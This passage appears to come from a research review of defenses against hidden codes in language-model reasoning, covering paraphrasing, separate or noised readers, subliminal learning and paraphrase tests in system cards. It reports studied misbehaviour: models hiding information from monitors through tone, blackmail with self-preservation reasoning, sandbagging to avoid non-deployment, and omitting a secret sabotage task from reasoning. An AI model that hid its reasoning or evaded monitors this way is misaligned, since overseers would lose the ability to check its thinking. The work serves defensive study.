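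*CoT-X* (2025) tested how much one model gains from another's reasoning, though not as a defense, by passing reasoning between eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. Larger models wrote reasoning that was more useful to many of the others, so having a small trusted model do the writing can make the text less useful. Reasoning also transferred better within a family than between families. A defender who wants useful text might therefore prefer a trusted model from the same family, although such a model may also be better at decoding a payload. That risk doesn't arise if the trusted model never sees the original.

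*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gave one model increasingly long opening sections of another model's reasoning and had it answer from them. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model benefited mostly because the text already contained the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so about 10 bits can encode one. If a later step needs only the answer, the defender can pass on those 10 bits and let a trusted model write everything else. On a set of logic puzzles, partial solutions also helped, and passing on only the final answer would have left them out.

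A defender can also have the trusted model settle only certain choices. Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues report in *Hand and Brain* that, in a synthetic case where they knew the code, this cut capacity from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision while task accuracy stayed at 0.96.

As with paraphrasing, a monitor still needs the original text, because the new reasoning shows how the trusted model would justify a step, not how the stronger model reached it.

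### Measuring how much a step matters

Before replacing a step, a developer might want to know whether the model relies on it. A simple test is to interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer. This test undervalues a sentence that sets up a calculation the model hasn't done yet. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead let the model finish its reasoning many times.

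They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten hard math problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace, with an average length of 144 sentences. They generated 100 continuations from each point in a trace and recorded the final answers. To find the influence of a sentence $S$, they compared continuations that began with $S$ to continuations in which the model had written a different sentence $T$ at that point:

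$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when $S$ is present, and $A'$ is the final answer when $T$ replaces it. The condition $T \not\approx S$ keeps only the redraws whose meaning differs enough from $S$, according to an automated similarity score. Without this condition, many comparisons would be between two versions of the same sentence.

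Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence. Sentences that did calculations had less, because earlier sentences had usually determined the results. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, since the leading 6 needs only three. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of answering correctly rose sharply. The forced-answer test did not detect this increase, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

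A sentence can look unimportant in this test if the model writes the same idea again later. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues therefore kept only continuations in which the idea never came back. Removing statements such as "My primary goal is survival" barely changed what the model did. The divergence was 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points in a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Planning statements had more influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that the model decided by noticing the executive's weakness and planning to use it, and that the talk of survival was mostly a rationalization. They don't treat the result as proof that self-preservation plays no role.

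Other stated reasons may matter more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes mixed findings on whether models behave differently when they write that they are probably being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that such remarks had little effect on how several open-weight models behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse requests more often.

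The source of a replacement sentence also matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail reasoning. Sentences written by people or taken from other models or contexts had little effect on the blackmail rate. When the researchers resampled the step until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. The model continued as if nothing had changed after 24.5 percent of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4 percent of the resampled ones. On math problems the pattern reversed, with 9.2 percent for handwritten sentences and 32.3 percent for resampled ones.

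Tests in which another model rewrites or replaces the reasoning are hard to interpret, because the original model may ignore the new step and work out the result again. Its accuracy would then not drop, even though the defense removed something it had been using.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each step raised or lowered the model's chance of reaching its final answer. They point out that the divergence in *Thought Anchors* doesn't show whether a step moved the model toward that answer or away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. The divergence also becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing, because few redraws differ enough in meaning to pass the filter.

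Du and colleagues collected 1,800 responses to math problems from each of three small Qwen3 models and generated 50 continuations from every step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95 percent confident that it changed the probability of the eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the smallest model, only about 2 percent of steps met this threshold. In one trace, two steps suggested that the model might have made an error, but only one had an effect, raising the probability of the eventual answer from about 52 to 94 percent.

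Models that read the text could not reliably identify the consequential steps. The best untrained judge scored only about one-ninth of the highest score that sampling noise allowed. Training helped much more on responses with wrong answers than on correct ones, where the trained models reached only 10 to 20 percent of that maximum. A defender therefore can't rely on reading a trace to decide which steps are safe to replace.

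Resampling gives a better indication, but it takes a lot of compute. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence of a 144-sentence trace produces 14,400 continuations. If the trace is about 4,200 tokens long, as in *Thought Anchors*, and the continuations average half that length, they total around 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

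### Hidden content that resampling misses

These experiments measure how much an answer depends on a step, but they don't separate the effect of the step's ordinary meaning from the effect of anything hidden in it. *Thought Anchors* filters out the most useful evidence for separating them, the redraws that say the same thing in other words. If the answers changed between those redraws, wording would be affecting the result. Comparing redraws with different meanings can't show this, because both the wording and the meaning change.

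Resampling can also miss a code that the model uses every time. Suppose a model works out a fact from the question and always encodes it in the next sentence, whatever else that sentence says. Every redraw then contains the same payload, so the final answers don't change and the measured influence is zero, even though the later steps may depend completely on the code. Du and colleagues describe a similar case without hidden content, where a step computes a necessary part of a logical expression but has no measured influence because the model always gets that part right when it starts again from any earlier point. Deleting or rewriting the sentence that carries the code could reveal the dependence.

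Redundancy can also make an important step look unimportant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that after researchers intervened on one important step, the model could still recover the right answer from the others. Likewise, if a model repeats a payload in several sentences, each will look unimportant by itself.

Small effects spread over many steps are also hard to detect. With 100 continuations and a success rate near 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is about 7. Du and colleagues reduce this noise by pooling neighboring steps, but their threshold still excludes a series of steps that each change the success rate by 3 points.

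All these measures also cover only the model's own answer or action. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the answer's probability after each step without resampling. The probability often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of performance. The later steps contributed nothing to that answer, but they could still carry a payload to another model or into a training set. Dropping them would prevent this with little effect on performance.

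An experiment by Macar and colleagues is the closest resampling has come to testing unstated content. They gave the 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which this hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the trace cut off at a given sentence, and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence.

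The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint affects many small decisions about what to recall and when to reconsider. Across their full set of traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen a hint.

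The text carried the influence of the hint to a reader that had never seen it. This doesn't show that the text contained a private code, because a one-sided argument can persuade a reader that shares no code with its author, and the same model wrote and read the text. A blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, reports that the effect transfers across model families, based on tests of the same traces on two smaller models. That would fit an influence carried by ordinary meaning. Some of the rise may also come from how the researchers selected the traces, since a trace that ends in a particular answer will tend to lead there whether or not a hint prompted it.

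In Du and colleagues' own test with hints, the text seemed to matter much less. They gave a small Qwen3 model 100 stories in which the author had clearly behaved badly, and added a hint suggesting otherwise. Without the hint, 58 percent of responses contained at least one consequential step. With it, only 15 percent did, and the model agreed with the hint 95 percent of the time. This is compatible with Macar and colleagues' result, because the two tests handled the hint differently. Du and colleagues kept it in the prompt, where it could determine the answer by itself, so the steps had little left to change. Macar and colleagues removed it, so it could influence the answer only through the text.

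Resampling a step with the hint still in the context would bring the bias back. A model that was not given the hint could reproduce the bias only by making the same mistake independently.

Macar and colleagues also studied how Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. They changed only the name on each resume, to suggest a Black woman or a White man. Across eight resumes, an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision was associated with which kinds of sentences appeared in the reasoning. This figure comes from a regression, so some of those sentences may have accompanied the decision without causing it. To the extent that they did cause it, the name affected the decision through what the reasoning mentioned, such as that an applicant might be overqualified, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve that content. If a trusted model instead wrote the assessment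 from the resume without the name, the name could not influence the assessment, but the decision would then rest on the trusted model's judgment of the applicant.

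## Changing the weights of the model that writes or reads

Noise, paraphrase and regeneration all alter the text, but a defender can instead change the weights of the model that writes or reads it. A payload is useful only to a reader that can decode it. If the code depends on details of one model's weights, a reader with different weights should be unable to decode the payload but still able to read the ordinary language around it.

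This defense reduces only how much of the payload one particular reader can use. The mutual information between payload and text stays the same, and the payload remains available to any other reader that knows the code, or to a model that later trains on the text. The steganographic gap can measure the reduction because it compares readers, but the data processing bound can't.

### Ways to separate the writer from the reader

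The easiest method is to add a small random number to each of the reader's weights. But if the same noisy copy both writes and reads, the noise changes both encoding and decoding, and the two may still match. So the defender has to use the noisy weights only for reading, or draw new noise at each handover.

A more thorough method is to give the text to a separate model that started from different random weights and, ideally, learned from different data. Hoagy proposed this in 2022 in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, where one system writes a note and a second decodes it and continues. Hoagy compared the two systems to two image-compression programs, which would preserve similar features but store them differently.

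With a pool of more than two models, each must use the others' notes. Models trained together may settle on a shared code. *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* also mentions that some ways of hiding information may be "natural", so that separate models would find them independently. Hoagy expected varied training data to make this less likely but thought it needed to be tested experimentally.

The last method is to stop gradients, which set the direction in which training changes each weight, from passing between the reader and the writer. In the comments on *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Ray suggested this as a barrier similar to using separate models, but weaker.

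These methods work only if the code is specific to the writer's weights, the reader can't learn it, and the reader still gets the useful content. Nobody appears to have published a direct test that hides a known payload in realistic monitored reasoning, changes the weights of the writer or the reader, and measures how much of the payload and the task performance survives. The evidence on each condition therefore comes from related experiments.

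### Whether the code belongs to one set of weights

In the closest experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained three models on a coin-tracking task. The first reasons in plain words, the second uses one code word for each side of the coin, and the third uses two interchangeable code words for each side. They then gave each model's reasoning to the others and measured the normalized gap, which is the share of the writer's benefit from the text that another reader does not get.

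| Code in the text | Reader | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two words per side | Knows no code | 0.92 |
| One word per side | Knows no code | 0.70 |
| Two words per side | Knows one word per side | 0.29 |
| Either code | The model that wrote the text | About 0 |

A reader that knew no code lost most of the benefit, as predicted, but a reader that knew half of the larger code lost less than a third of the benefit. The reader was missing two code words in both the second and third rows of the table, yet the gaps were very different. This is probably because the text also showed in plain words whether each flip changed the side, so a reader that recognized one code word could work out the others. Partial overlap between two codes can therefore let through much more information than the number of shared words suggests.

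The experiment shows how a mismatch affects a reader. Because the researchers chose each model's code, it can't show whether separately trained models would develop mismatched codes.

Some hidden content doesn't depend on a private code. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to summarize loan applications in a more positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning it. Nationality determined the correct decision. Judging by income and expenses alone gives the right decision 70 percent of the time, but the trained model was right 88 percent of the time using its summaries. The base model, which had never learned the scheme, did equally well with the same summaries. Replacing the reader would not have removed the hidden signal, because a favorable tone influences any competent reader.

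### Subliminal learning

A larger body of evidence on whether hidden signals depend on particular weights comes from *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on text that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same procedure. A "teacher" model, told to love cats, continues sequences of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything but numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student may then say cats when asked for its favorite animal.

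Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required teacher and student to share a base model. They explained it by the shared starting weights, and a simplified version of the argument fits in two lines. Let the student start from weights $\theta_0$ and let the teacher have weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that includes the trait. If $J(x)$ describes how the outputs on input $x$ respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

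$$\delta \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\bigr]\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's direction, and usually moves toward it, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because the same change $\Delta$ would have a different effect on those weights.

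*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes a related explanation, in which the teacher turns its bias into numbers almost as arbitrarily as a random network would. Only a student with nearly the same internal structure could recover the bias from the numbers. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier work.

Several later experiments support the finding that transfer depends on a shared base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would pass between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, in both directions. In four of the six cases the student named the animal less often than before training, and in the other two the rate rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested an ability, letter counting, using a teacher that was 97.6 percent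 accurate. Training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved a student with the same base, but a student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a control trained on an ordinary model's answers.

Other experiments found a weak effect between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same one million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

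*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) has the most systematic comparison. Tang, Anand and Paulo used versions of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, that differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student, and measured how much the preference increased in those students.

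| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four effects were statistically significant, so a shared start isn't necessary. But without it the typical increase was very small, which is roughly what a defender would want. However, one student that shared neither property with its teacher gained 61 points. Such cases may be rare in practice, because Tang and colleagues obtained many of their strongest results across models by training for so long that the students' general language ability got worse.

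They also found that the signal can be simple. They replaced numbers in an unbiased model's sequences with random draws that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number. Between copies of the same model, these sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Two different models might plausibly both use a code based on frequencies, though the researchers didn't establish that this part of the signal is what passes between them.

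The advantage of a shared base disappeared when students trained on the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of its text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Those probabilities carry much more information than text and can include the probability of the word "bear". When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from training, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

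Changing the prompt can also lose the signal, even when the weights stay the same. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with a standard system prompt, a short introductory instruction, in its context. The trained student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with that prompt but in only 12.9 percent with no prompt, close to the 8.9 percent before training. They concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Tang and colleagues dispute the role of the add-on matrices, because they also found the effect when they trained all of Pythia's weights.

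These experiments measure what a student learns from thousands of examples, whereas a reader of reasoning must decode a single text. They also mostly use numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites earlier work in which influence passed between models more easily through ordinary language, which is what written reasoning uses. So the number experiments may make separately trained readers look safer than they are.

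### Whether the reader can learn the code

A mismatch between writer and reader lasts only until the reader learns the code. Suppose a writer uses 16 phrasings for 16 payloads, and the reader receives the correct payload after each message. Examples of 15 different phrasings are enough to determine the whole code. With random payloads, this takes about 38 messages on average, far fewer than a training run provides.

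A capable reader may not need training to decode hidden content. Anwar and colleagues had two Qwen models reason for longer about text written in the one-word coin code, which the models didn't know. With more reasoning, the gap shrank and the models more often stated what the code words meant. That code was very simple, and a subtle statistical pattern would be much harder to work out from one text.

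CycleGAN supports Hoagy's worry about joint training, since its two networks had separate weights and still developed a shared code. A commenter on *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* asked why one would train the two models together instead of just connecting them. Connecting them without joint training may be better for models that already share a human language, though they would miss out on any legitimate skill they would gain from practicing together.

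A large pool should slow the process down. If each note goes at random to one of nine other models, and only one of them can decode a new code, the code helps in one handover out of nine, so training rewards it weakly. The reward grows as more models learn the code. Once eight of the nine can decode it, training rewards it almost as strongly as if a single model were reading its own notes. Hoagy's penalty is meant to prevent this spread by discouraging text that another model would have been unlikely to write. A code could still build up under the penalty, but only where the models' ways of hiding information happened to coincide.

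### Blocking gradients and rewards

When the intermediate is an internal vector or an image, a gradient can run from the reader's error back through the intermediate into the writer's weights. Developers can block it with a standard operation. Written words are discrete choices, so this gradient doesn't exist for them in the first place. Developers instead often train the writer by reinforcement learning, where the direction of change is

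$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(z)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_\phi(z)$ is the probability that a writer with weights $\phi$ produces text $z$, and $R$ is the reward. The formula does not include the reader's internal workings, but if $R$ depends on how well the reader does, the writer still learns to produce whatever text helps the reader. Ray's original scenario, in which developers keep successful chains and train on them, works the same way. For written reasoning, the defender therefore has to block the reward.

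In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) did this with a Gemini 1.5 Flash model. The model rewrote a synthetic loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewrite alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70 percent of the time.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also trained the rewriting step. The model's score rose above the best possible without using nationality, although it almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, performance fell sharply, which confirmed that the decisions depended on nationality. When the reward for the decision trained only the decision step, the score stayed near the best possible without nationality, and changing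 the nationality made no difference.

Freezing the reader's weights was not enough to prevent hidden communication. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded the rewriting step according to how well a frozen copy of a decision model did with the text. The writer learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to it. Although a frozen reader can't learn a new code, the writer can adapt to what the reader already understands. In a related analysis, the writer first found a strategy that needed little coordination with the reader, and later a better one that depended on both the writer and the reader.

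Blocking the reward means the writer no longer learns from results which notes are useful, so it relies on an overseer's judgment of what will help. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the writer would miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and they don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

### Noise in the weights

Adding noise to the weights avoids training a second model, but it works only if the noise disrupts the hidden code more easily than it disrupts ordinary reading. Suppose the reader chooses between two interpretations by comparing their internal scores, and the noise shifts the difference by a random amount with standard deviation $s$. The noise reverses about 0.1 percent of choices if the original difference was $3s$, and about 16 percent if it was $s$. The defense is therefore selective if hidden choices have smaller differences than ordinary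 ones. Repeating a payload in the same words does little to protect it, because the same weight noise, unlike noise in the text, affects every repetition similarly.

The main experiment on weight noise was designed to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests, rather than to defend against hidden content. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) expected noise to disrupt the deliberate underperformance before it destroyed the underlying ability. They tried five random draws at each of about 100 noise levels and compared the best score with the score without noise. The best score was at most 14 percent higher for ordinary models, and between 18 percent higher and about ten times as high for sandbagging models. Mistral Large, which did worse when told that a high score would prevent its deployment,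 went from 66.6 to 100 percent on 30 math problems under two of the noise draws.

This supports the general idea that noise can disable one learned behavior and leave another usable, but the researchers studied underperformance and didn't test the method on hidden messages. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later found the method unreliable even for detecting sandbagging, because noise also sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging.

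The usable range of noise is also small. Ordinary models generally got worse as the noise increased, and the models Tice and colleagues tested became incoherent when its standard deviation exceeded 0.01. Testing 100 noise levels with five random draws at each takes about 500 runs of each benchmark. A defense needs only one draw at a time, but each new draw makes the reader's stored internal vectors out of date, so the reader has to reprocess all the text so far.

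A model may also be able to detect added noise. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's activations (the internal values it computes as it reads) for one of two sentences, then asked the model which one. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all four models in the main tests were right at least about 80 percent of the time, and the two Qwen models reached 100 percent. Models could detect some disturbances that left their accuracy on easy comprehension questions above 95 percent. Telling random noise from dropout, which sets some activations to zero, was harder. After nine labeled pairs of examples, the best model averaged a little over 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

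If models can also recognize weight noise, a model could avoid its code during a noisy test and use it otherwise, so the test would understate the problem. The experiment doesn't show that they can, because its models could compare a disturbed sentence with an undisturbed one, while noise in the weights affects how a model reads every sentence. Recognition also matters less if the defender leaves the noise on all the time.

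### What a different reader costs

A separate reader must be able to use the writer's legitimate reasoning, and often it can. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), the tiny Qwen3-0.6B benefited from partial reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with a very different style. However, reasoning seemed to transfer better within a model family, as in *CoT-X*.

Training a writer to produce reasoning that another model can use may even improve the writer's own answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at a random point and had a frozen 3-billion-parameter Qwen model finish it. They rewarded the writer when the second model reached the correct answer. This reward had ten times the weight of the reward for the writer's own answer. Compared with training on the writer's answer alone, accuracy rose from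 76.2 to 77.0 percent on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, and from 11.6 to 14.8 percent on the 2024 AIME. The method added one continuation by the smaller model for each training sample.

Lee and colleagues rewarded the writer for text that another model could follow, which should discourage a code that only the writer knows, but they didn't test for hidden content. Their reader came from the same family as the writer and never changed, and Farquhar and colleagues' writer learned to pass hidden information to a frozen reader under a similar reward. Switching among unrelated readers during training would make that harder.

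Each unrelated reader needs its own full pretraining run, because it must start from different weights. Fine-tuning several copies of one base model takes much less compute, but in the subliminal learning experiments hidden influence passed most easily between such copies. A developer can avoid the additional runs by using another company's model as the reader, but if that model is weaker, it may fail to use some of the writer's better ideas even when the writer states them openly.

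## Testing whether models rely on hidden content

All of these defenses have drawbacks, and a developer has little reason to accept them if its models gain nothing from hidden content. The same alterations can help the developer test whether they do. If hidden content helps a model reach the right answer, destroying it should lower the model's performance. If performance stays the same, the benefit of the reasoning probably comes from the text's ordinary meaning.

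### What the inference assumes

Suppose a model scores $a_0$ points with its original reasoning and $a_1$ with an altered version. As a rough approximation, the loss is

$$a_0-a_1 = rH + C + S.$$

Here $H$ is the number of points the model gains from hidden content, and $r$ is the share of that gain the alteration destroys. $C$ is the loss from damage to the ordinary content, and $S$ is the loss from a style that is unfamiliar to the model or hard for it to learn.

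The developer wants to know $H$ but measures only the total. If hidden content adds 20 points to the score and a paraphraser destroys 5 percent of that benefit, the score falls by 1 point, which could easily be chance. If there is no hidden content but the paraphraser garbles some calculations, the score might fall by 10 points. $C$ can also be negative. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's examples, the paraphraser corrected a multiplication, and enough corrections like that could cancel out the loss from disrupting a hidden code.

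The test also needs a task on which written reasoning improves the model's score, because otherwise there is no gain to lose. The hidden content has to matter for that task too. Removing a message meant for another model, or a hidden result that the model can easily work out again from the question, could leave the score unchanged.

### Early tests on short reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried this on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question. The reasoning averaged four sentences.

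Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on. They didn't show it the question, to reduce the chance that it would steer the text toward the right answer. Each time, the original model continued reasoning from the paraphrase and then answered. They didn't simply paraphrase the whole text because the last sentences almost always state the answer, and the original model would have repeated it.

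Accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched accuracy with the original text on almost all tasks, however much of the text they paraphrased. They concluded that the wording was unlikely to contain information responsible for the gains from reasoning. But on most of the tasks those gains were small:

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
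| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | +15.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | +4.4 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68% | 71% | +3.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | +2.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | +1.0 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | +0.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |

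On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning added less than five points, so even a perfect paraphraser could hardly have revealed a useful code. Only the algebra questions gained enough from reasoning to give the test much chance of detecting one. After the paraphrased part, the model also wrote the rest of each trace in its own words with the question still in its context, so it could have reintroduced a code there.

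Lanham and colleagues tested a different explanation, that the model benefits just from having more tokens to compute over. They replaced the reasoning with filler text, rows of periods ranging in length from zero up to the longest of the 100 samples for that question. The filler didn't raise accuracy on any task, and longer filler slightly lowered it on some, such as TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Nobody had trained the model to use filler, so the result doesn't rule out that a model could learn to.

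These results are now mainly of historical interest. Developers had trained this model on human ratings to be a helpful assistant, and it wrote a few sentences at a time. Today's reasoning models write far longer traces, and their developers train them heavily on whether the final answer is right. Ray expected this kind of training to produce codes.

### Training a fresh model on paraphrased reasoning

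Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while it is still working forces it to continue from text it would not have written, which makes $S$ hard to control. In exploratory runs, Roger found that asking a model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on math problems by 7 percent. For its main experiment, the 2025 study, which also included the word dropout test, therefore changed the reasoning before training instead.

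Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, starting from a base model. If that training produced a code, the code should appear in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, but the base model shouldn't have learned it. Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase the 10,000 correct math traces from the word dropout test. Roger then trained one copy of the base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. At test time, each copy wrote its own reasoning in the style it had learned, without a paraphraser.

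The two copies had very similar accuracy on MATH, a standard set of math problems. Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. They scored much lower overall, but training on the paraphrases instead of the originals again made little difference.

The controls with no reasoning or only counting show how large an effect the experiment could have found. Real reasoning raised scores by more than 50 points over no reasoning, a much larger benefit than on any of Lanham and colleagues' tasks. If a code had contributed a large part of that benefit, its effect would have been large enough to detect.

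Roger also estimated how much of the benefit could still be hidden. Roger judged from the paraphrases that they had broken at least a fifth of any link between surface form and content. If $r$ is at least 0.2, and neither $C$ nor $S$ is negative, $H$ is at most five times the measured loss. Roger put this limit at about 7 points, which implies a measured loss of about 1.4. A 5-point loss on a future model would be much more worrying, because by the same reasoning up to 25 points could be hidden, or half of a 50-point benefit.

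The limit is uncertain. Each score came from 1,500 answers and had a standard error of about 1 point. If the errors were independent, the true loss could plausibly have been as large as 4 points, which would raise the limit to about 20. Roger tested all the models on the same questions, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. Points are also an imperfect measure of how much thinking is hidden because, as Roger notes, a small amount of visible reasoning may account for most of the benefit. A model could then do much of its thinking in code and gain only a few points from it.

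In a variation, Roger cut each trace into chunks before paraphrasing and used slightly different instructions, which made the style less consistent. Several models did slightly worse when trained on these chunked paraphrases. The chunking may have broken more of a hidden code, or the uneven style may have been harder to learn. Roger also filtered traces only in the main experiment, dropping the roughly 10 percent whose length the paraphraser had changed by a quarter or more.

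### Tests in system cards

Anthropic now uses this method on some of its own models before releasing them. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes a test on 11,000 math traces from the model's reinforcement learning. The paraphraser was a newer model than before, Claude Sonnet 4, and its revised instructions made it repeat large chunks of the original less often. Anthropic trained one copy of the Opus 4.6 base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrased ones, then tested both on the 2025 AIME, a math competition, with 16 attempts at each question.

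The copies performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that humans can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses from its reasoning on math tasks. Because the test was expensive, Anthropic ran it on a version from before training ended. Most of the reinforcement learning had already taken place by then, and Anthropic expects any encoded reasoning to develop gradually.

The 2025 AIME has 30 problems, so each copy gave 480 answers. Even with the problems held fixed, random variation between attempts could give the difference between the two scores a standard error of up to 3.2 points. The standard error would be smaller if each copy solved most of the problems either almost always or almost never. In the worst case, a real loss of 5 points, the size that would worry Roger, would be hard to tell from chance.

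Anthropic repeated the test in April on 9,000 traces from Claude Mythos Preview, using the same paraphraser but an internal math benchmark, and again found very similar performance. It also warned that even if the reasoning contains no code, the model may leave out information a monitor needs.

The Opus 4.6 results illustrate that warning. In a sabotage test where the model had instructions to carry out a secret side task, it mentioned the task in its reasoning 26 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for Opus 4.5. A paraphrase test on math can't explain this drop or detect thoughts that the model leaves out of its reasoning.

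According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading developer that had publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning as of April 2026. OpenAI later judged that GPT-6 Astra can't hide its reasoning this way. That judgment is about the model's ability, while the paraphrase test measures how much a model gains from codes it already uses.

Results from one model may not hold for the next. Anthropic described the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as ordinary language that people could consistently understand. By June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, described the reasoning of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret, with more jargon. Such text may contain no hidden content, but a weaker paraphraser is more likely to distort its meaning or copy difficult phrases verbatim.

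### Why either outcome is ambiguous

If training on paraphrases works as well as training on the originals, the hidden content may have survived the paraphrasing. Suppose a model uses a numbered list before one kind of step and a bulleted list before another. A paraphraser that always swaps the two kinds of list preserves the pattern, and a model trained on the paraphrases can still learn it. To prevent this, Roger gave the paraphraser rules for standardizing the text and let it choose its wording partly at random. Roger acknowledges that it's unclear how thoroughly this worked.

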